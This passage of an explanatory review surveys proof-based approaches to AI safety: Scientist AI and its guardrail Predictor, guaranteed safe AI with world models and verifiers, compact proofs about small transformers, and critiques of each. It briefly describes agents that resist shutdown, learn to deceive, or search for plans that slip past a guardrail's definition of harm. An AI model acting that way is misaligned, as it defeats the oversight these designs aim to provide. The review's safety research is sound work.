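Their system produces both kinds of answer. In about 9% of runs (19.4% on ProverQA, the highest share), the prover replaced the model's "uncertain" with an answer it had derived itself. That derivation determined the final answer, even if some of its premises came from the model. In nearly all the other runs, the system kept the model's verdict, and the accepted steps may have played no part in it.

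Some of the derivations that did determine an answer were bad, such as the wrong proofs from contradictory premises. But because those derivations had produced the answers, Canoğlu and Qara could trace each of these errors to the formulas that caused it.

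## Can the safety of an AI system rest on explicit theories and proofs?

Developers mostly judge whether an AI system is safe by testing it, but tests cover only the situations someone has tried. *AI and World Models* (Worden, 2026) compares this with testing a program that multiplies by looking up answers in a huge table of unknown origin. If the program passes 120 tests, 120 entries are right, and any of the others may be wrong. People trust a pocket calculator because its designers can prove that its method works for every pair of numbers, and tests then confirm that the device follows the method. Worden argues that a large neural network is more like the table, because it consists of billions of connection weights and nobody has a shorter theory that predicts what it will do.

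Three research proposals try to base the safety of AI systems on explicit theories or proofs. Scientist AI is a design for a system that reasons from explicit theories about the world. Guaranteed safe AI checks a system's behavior against a mathematical model of its effects. Compact proofs establish facts about the trained network itself.

### Answers from many theories

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that the main danger comes from agents, systems that act in the world to achieve goals. An agent trained to maximize a reward may pursue something its developers never intended, and almost any goal gives it a reason to resist shutdown. A system trained to imitate people may also learn to deceive as people do. They propose an alternative, Scientist AI, which has no goals of its own. Its world model generates theories that explain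 the data, and its inference machine uses them to answer questions with probabilities.

Like PWL, the system would hold a posterior over many theories. This protects it against overconfidence when several theories fit the data. Suppose that engineers want to raise the temperature in a chemical reactor, and two theories fit all past measurements. The first has a posterior of 70% and gives a 0.1% chance of an explosion. The second has a posterior of 30% and gives a 40% chance. A system that keeps only the more probable theory reports a risk of 0.1%. A system that averages over both reports

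0.7 × 0.1% + 0.3 × 40% ≈ 12%.

If the engineers accept risks of up to 1%, the first system approves the change and the second blocks it. Bengio and colleagues want to use Scientist AI as a guardrail in this way, to estimate the harm from actions that a less trustworthy AI agent proposes. But averaging helps only if the system has generated the dangerous theory and gives it enough weight. With a posterior of 0.01%, the second theory would add only 0.004 percentage points to the estimate.

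The 2025 paper is a research plan. According to the paper, the system should become safer with more computing power, because its training objective has a single best solution (the correct conditional probabilities) and more computation brings the system closer to it. The firm guarantees hold only in the limit. The paper also warns that anyone could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next to reach some goal and feeding it the results.

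### Statements, explanations and a proof sketch

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) work out part of this plan mathematically in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their Predictor is a network that estimates the posterior probability of statements in ordinary language, mathematics or code, given a fixed set of training records.

The records separate what someone said from what is true. In one example, the Flat Earth Society's website stated in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upward. The training data would record that the society made this claim. The claim itself would be a separate statement, whose truth the Predictor never observes and to which it has to assign a probability. Training therefore rewards the Predictor for explaining why people write what they write, whereas an ordinary language model learns to imitate what they write.

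The Predictor can answer a question directly or with the help of a second network, the Explainer, which proposes further statements that bear on the question. Suppose someone asks whether a conjecture follows from certain axioms, and the Explainer proposes a lemma. The Predictor gives the lemma a probability of 0.9. It gives the conjecture a probability of 0.95 if the lemma is true and 0.3 if it is false. The answer is then

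0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.885.

In practice, the system would average over several sets of proposed statements, which it can return with the answer. Bengio and colleagues compare the returned statements to a proof sketch. A reader can see that the answer depends on the lemma and can question the figure of 0.95. But no stated rule leads from the lemma to the conjecture, so a proof checker cannot verify that step.

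The trace is faithful in a limited sense. When the Predictor uses the Explainer, the probabilities in the trace determine the answer, but the trace doesn't show how the network computed each one. According to the paper, the network may also contain beliefs that never appear as statements.

### The assumptions behind the two arguments

One of the paper's two arguments concerns accuracy. It relies on several assumptions:

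- The system's language can express a correct causal model of the world.
- The data reveal more and more about that model, and nobody has selected them to steer the system.
- The Predictor interprets statements as people intend them.
- With more computation, the Predictor's answers converge to the posterior.

The paper proves that the Predictor will rarely be confident where the posterior is not, but the proof relies heavily on the last assumption, convergence, and takes only a few lines as a result. The posterior can also be wrong if the data are poor, so an accurate Predictor may still miss a hazard that the data don't reveal.

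The safety argument concerns whether training could produce a Predictor that systematically hides danger. If developers train several systems to forecast bank failures and keep the one whose forecasts most often come true, they might select one whose alarming forecasts cause bank runs. The design rules this out by forbidding any training signal that depends on what happens after the system releases an answer, although the Predictor may still learn to predict the effects of its answers.

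A guardrail then decides whether to release each answer. Designers specify a harmful event, and the guardrail withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the estimated log-odds of that event by a set amount or more. (The odds are the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and the log-odds are their logarithm.) A Predictor counts as dangerous if its released answers would together raise the risk above a second limit, despite the guardrail. The main theorem states that

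probability of getting a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

The paper groups untrained, randomly initialized Predictors by how far their answers are from the posterior. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and C limits the factor by which training can increase that share within a group. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million.

The theorem follows almost immediately from these definitions, so the main question is whether C and R are small. Nobody can compute either directly. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. For example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot might have to misjudge 100 dangerous messages to each of 100 users. If one Predictor in 100 makes any given mistake and the mistakes are independent, only one in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ makes all 10,000.

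The paper says that this number is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But if one blind spot, such as a failure to recognize slow manipulation, causes all 10,000 mistakes, they aren't independent, and the share could be close to one in 100. According to an appendix, the estimate breaks down if dangerous errors are among the most common ways for a Predictor to be slightly wrong. Researchers could disprove a claimed value of R by finding many dangerous Predictors, but failing to find any wouldn't prove that R is small.

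Small risks can also add up. Suppose the guardrail allows increases of less than 0.1 in the log-odds, and 50 answers each add 0.09. Together they add 4.5, which multiplies the odds of harm by about 90 and raises a probability of 0.1% to about 8%. The paper therefore also has to assume that the guardrail would keep the total risk acceptable if the Predictor matched the posterior exactly.

So far this is a theory without a working system. The 2026 paper reports no experiments. It lists requirements for converting raw text into records but gives no finished method. Its claim that the Predictor could match the abilities of ordinary language models is also untested. The theorem does not cover misuse, honest mistakes or the safety of agents that use the Predictor.

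### A world model, a specification and a verifier

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Bengio, describe a framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that anyone can check.

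For a simple example, suppose a neural network controls the pump of a water tank that overflows at 100 centimetres. According to the world model, a running pump adds at most 5 centimetres a minute, and the drain removes at least 1 centimetre a minute while there is water in the tank. The specification is

∀t (level(t) ≤ 100),

which means that the level is at most 100 centimetres at every minute t. A small program overrides the network and lets the pump run only when the level is 96 or lower.

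The proof has two cases. If the pump runs, the level was at most 96, so a minute later it is at most 96 + 5 − 1 = 100. If the pump is off, the level can't rise. A tank that starts at or below 100 centimetres therefore never exceeds that level. The proof doesn't use the network's weights, so it holds whatever the network does.

If the drain is blocked, the level can reach 101. The designers can add this possibility to the world model and accept a bound on the probability of an overflow instead of a guarantee. If the probability of a blockage is at most one in a million per day, the probability of an overflow within a year is at most 365 in a million, or about 0.04%. The specification may also leave something out. A network that never turns on the pump satisfies it, but firefighters may then find the tank empty.

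Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began funding this approach in 2024 through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple designed. The original plan was to use advanced AI to help experts build world models and specifications, and to produce proofs for a "gatekeeper" that controls what other AI systems may do. Planned applications included energy networks and telecommunications, where engineers already have mathematical models of much of the system.

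### Proofs about a trained network

The proof about the tank works because a simple program can override the network. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) instead proved how accurate trained networks are. They used mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out from a network's weights what procedure it has learned.

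Researchers trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, and the networks were right on 99.92% of them on average. Each proof has two parts. The first is a general theorem that a certain program never overestimates the accuracy of any network of this type. The second is a run of that program on the weights of one network, which gives a guaranteed minimum for its accuracy. The researchers measure the length of the proof by the number of arithmetic operations in this run.

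The simplest program tries every input. To find a shorter way, Gross and colleagues first worked out how the networks solve the task. A transformer's attention step assigns a weight to each item in the input. In these networks, a number's weight grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number increases by 1, so the largest number gets most of the weight. The network then copies the number with the most weight, and the order of the numbers hardly matters.

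This lets the proof check far fewer inputs. Attention produces a weighted average, so, roughly speaking, a mixture of two distracting numbers can't do more damage than the worse of the two alone. To cover the input 40, 5, 12, 20, the proof needs to check only simpler inputs such as 40, 5, 5, 20 and 40, 12, 12, 20, which contain the largest number, the last number and at most one other. Even shorter proofs group together all numbers well below the largest and allow for the worst case within the group.

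| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only the simpler inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group the small numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding minimums | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The proofs in the last two rows differ in how they combine the contributions of different parts of the network. Suppose one part contributes 10 when y = 0 and nothing when y = 1, and another part does the opposite. The total is always 10. A proof that takes the minimum of each part separately gets 0 + 0 = 0, because it lets y have a different value for each part. The better method first moves the average effect of y from one part to the other, so the first part is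 always 10 and the second is always 0. This method roughly doubles the guaranteed accuracy.

A proof has to allow for the worst possible effect of anything the researchers don't understand. With one crude approximation, the guaranteed accuracy fell to about 0.0003%, although the networks were almost always right. The guarantees improved when the explanations were better. For example, some proofs describe attention by a single pattern that depends only on the size of the numbers, and they tended to guarantee higher accuracy for networks that followed this pattern more closely.

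Larger networks make the problem worse. Suppose the right answer leads by five points and ten unexplained parts can each change that lead by one point. Their effects may mostly cancel out, but a proof that can't show this has to allow for a change of ten points, which is more than the lead. Gross and colleagues call the accumulation of such errors a major obstacle. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why small errors cancel out, and suggest that future work may have to accept estimates for typical cases instead of worst-case proofs.

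Their networks had a single layer and lacked components that every large language model has. Later work has extended the method, but still on a very small scale. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) lists two follow-ups. It presents compact proofs mainly as a way to compare explanations, since a more accurate explanation should give a tighter bound and a shorter proof. In one follow-up, *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2024), Wu and colleagues studied small networks that combine elements of a mathematical group. Their proof ran three times as fast as trying every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks.

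### Can anyone write down the world?

Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that a proof can only be about a model, and that no model captures the physical world precisely enough for strong guarantees. A guarantee against a threat such as an engineered virus would require modeling human bodies and societies and measuring their current state.

Supporters reply that a model doesn't have to be exact and can give ranges or probabilities, as the model of the drain does. Engineers can also restrict a device so that a simple model is enough. Worden gives the example of steam locomotives, which run on rails, so their safety case can ignore streets, fields and beaches. Such restrictions work for water tanks and perhaps for power grids, but a general-purpose assistant that talks to millions of people has no comparable limits on the situations it encounters.

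Worden therefore argues that a guardrail's world model must also cover people and their behavior. Scientist AI is meant to do this by learning from what people write. But Worden also wants the world model to consist of symbolic rules or conventional software, so that engineers can prove things about it. Scientist AI's Predictor is a neural network, so it does not meet this requirement. Nobody has built a model that covers human society and is simple enough for such proofs.

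### Can anyone define harm?

The specification for the tank omitted the requirement that it contain water, and harm to people is much harder to define. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, point out that a mathematical guarantee of safety can be too narrow and still allow a catastrophe. Bengio and colleagues (2025) agree that the problem is serious, writing that it appears impossible to formally define the difference between right and wrong without listing every case.

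They propose describing harm in ordinary language and letting the system consider several interpretations. Suppose the rule forbids "serious injury", and the system assigns a 40% probability to this including psychological injury. If a plan has a 50% chance of causing psychological injury and no other risk, the estimated risk is 20%, which is high enough for a cautious guardrail to block the plan. The 2026 paper adds that the definition doesn't have to be perfect, because training never rewards the Predictor for getting around it.

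This reply is weaker when the guardrail supervises an AI agent, because the agent may search for any plan that the guardrail allows, including plans that exploit gaps in the definition of harm. Bengio and colleagues themselves write that a definition able to withstand such a search would arguably already solve the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems do what people intend.

### Can proofs keep up with AI?

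Worden claims that nobody can prove a general property of a large neural network and that the only way to predict its output is to run it. The compact proofs show that this isn't true of every network, since one of them covers 16.8 million inputs without testing each one. But no one has come close to proving anything similar about a large language model.

The proof about the tank avoids this difficulty because it only concerns the program that overrides the network. But more capable systems will need longer proofs, and Dickson doubts that AI will become good enough at helping with them before it becomes dangerous. AI provers have improved enormously since he wrote this, as OpenAI's mathematical results of 2026 show, which weakens his objection about the proofs themselves. However, those provers work on precisely stated problems, and proofs about real software remain difficult.

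A safe design helps only if developers use it. Dung and Mai compared seven approaches to AI safety against seven problems that might make them fail. Scientist AI seemed resistant to four, including deception by the system, and its resistance to two others was unclear. The remaining problem was lower capability. Dung and Mai expect Scientist AI to be much less capable than conventionally trained systems for the foreseeable future, which would give companies a strong incentive not to use it. They suggest that publicly funded projects could develop it instead. In response to such concerns, Bengio and colleagues argue that the Predictor could in principle retain everything a language model learns, and that separate, inspectable software could let it search for information and use tools.

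Dung and Mai recommend combining several safety methods. If ten methods each fail 10% of the time and the failures are independent, all ten fail together only once in ten billion cases. If they always fail together, ten methods are no better than one. The failures of a guardrail and a verifier that share a world model would be partly correlated, because both would miss any hazard missing from the model.
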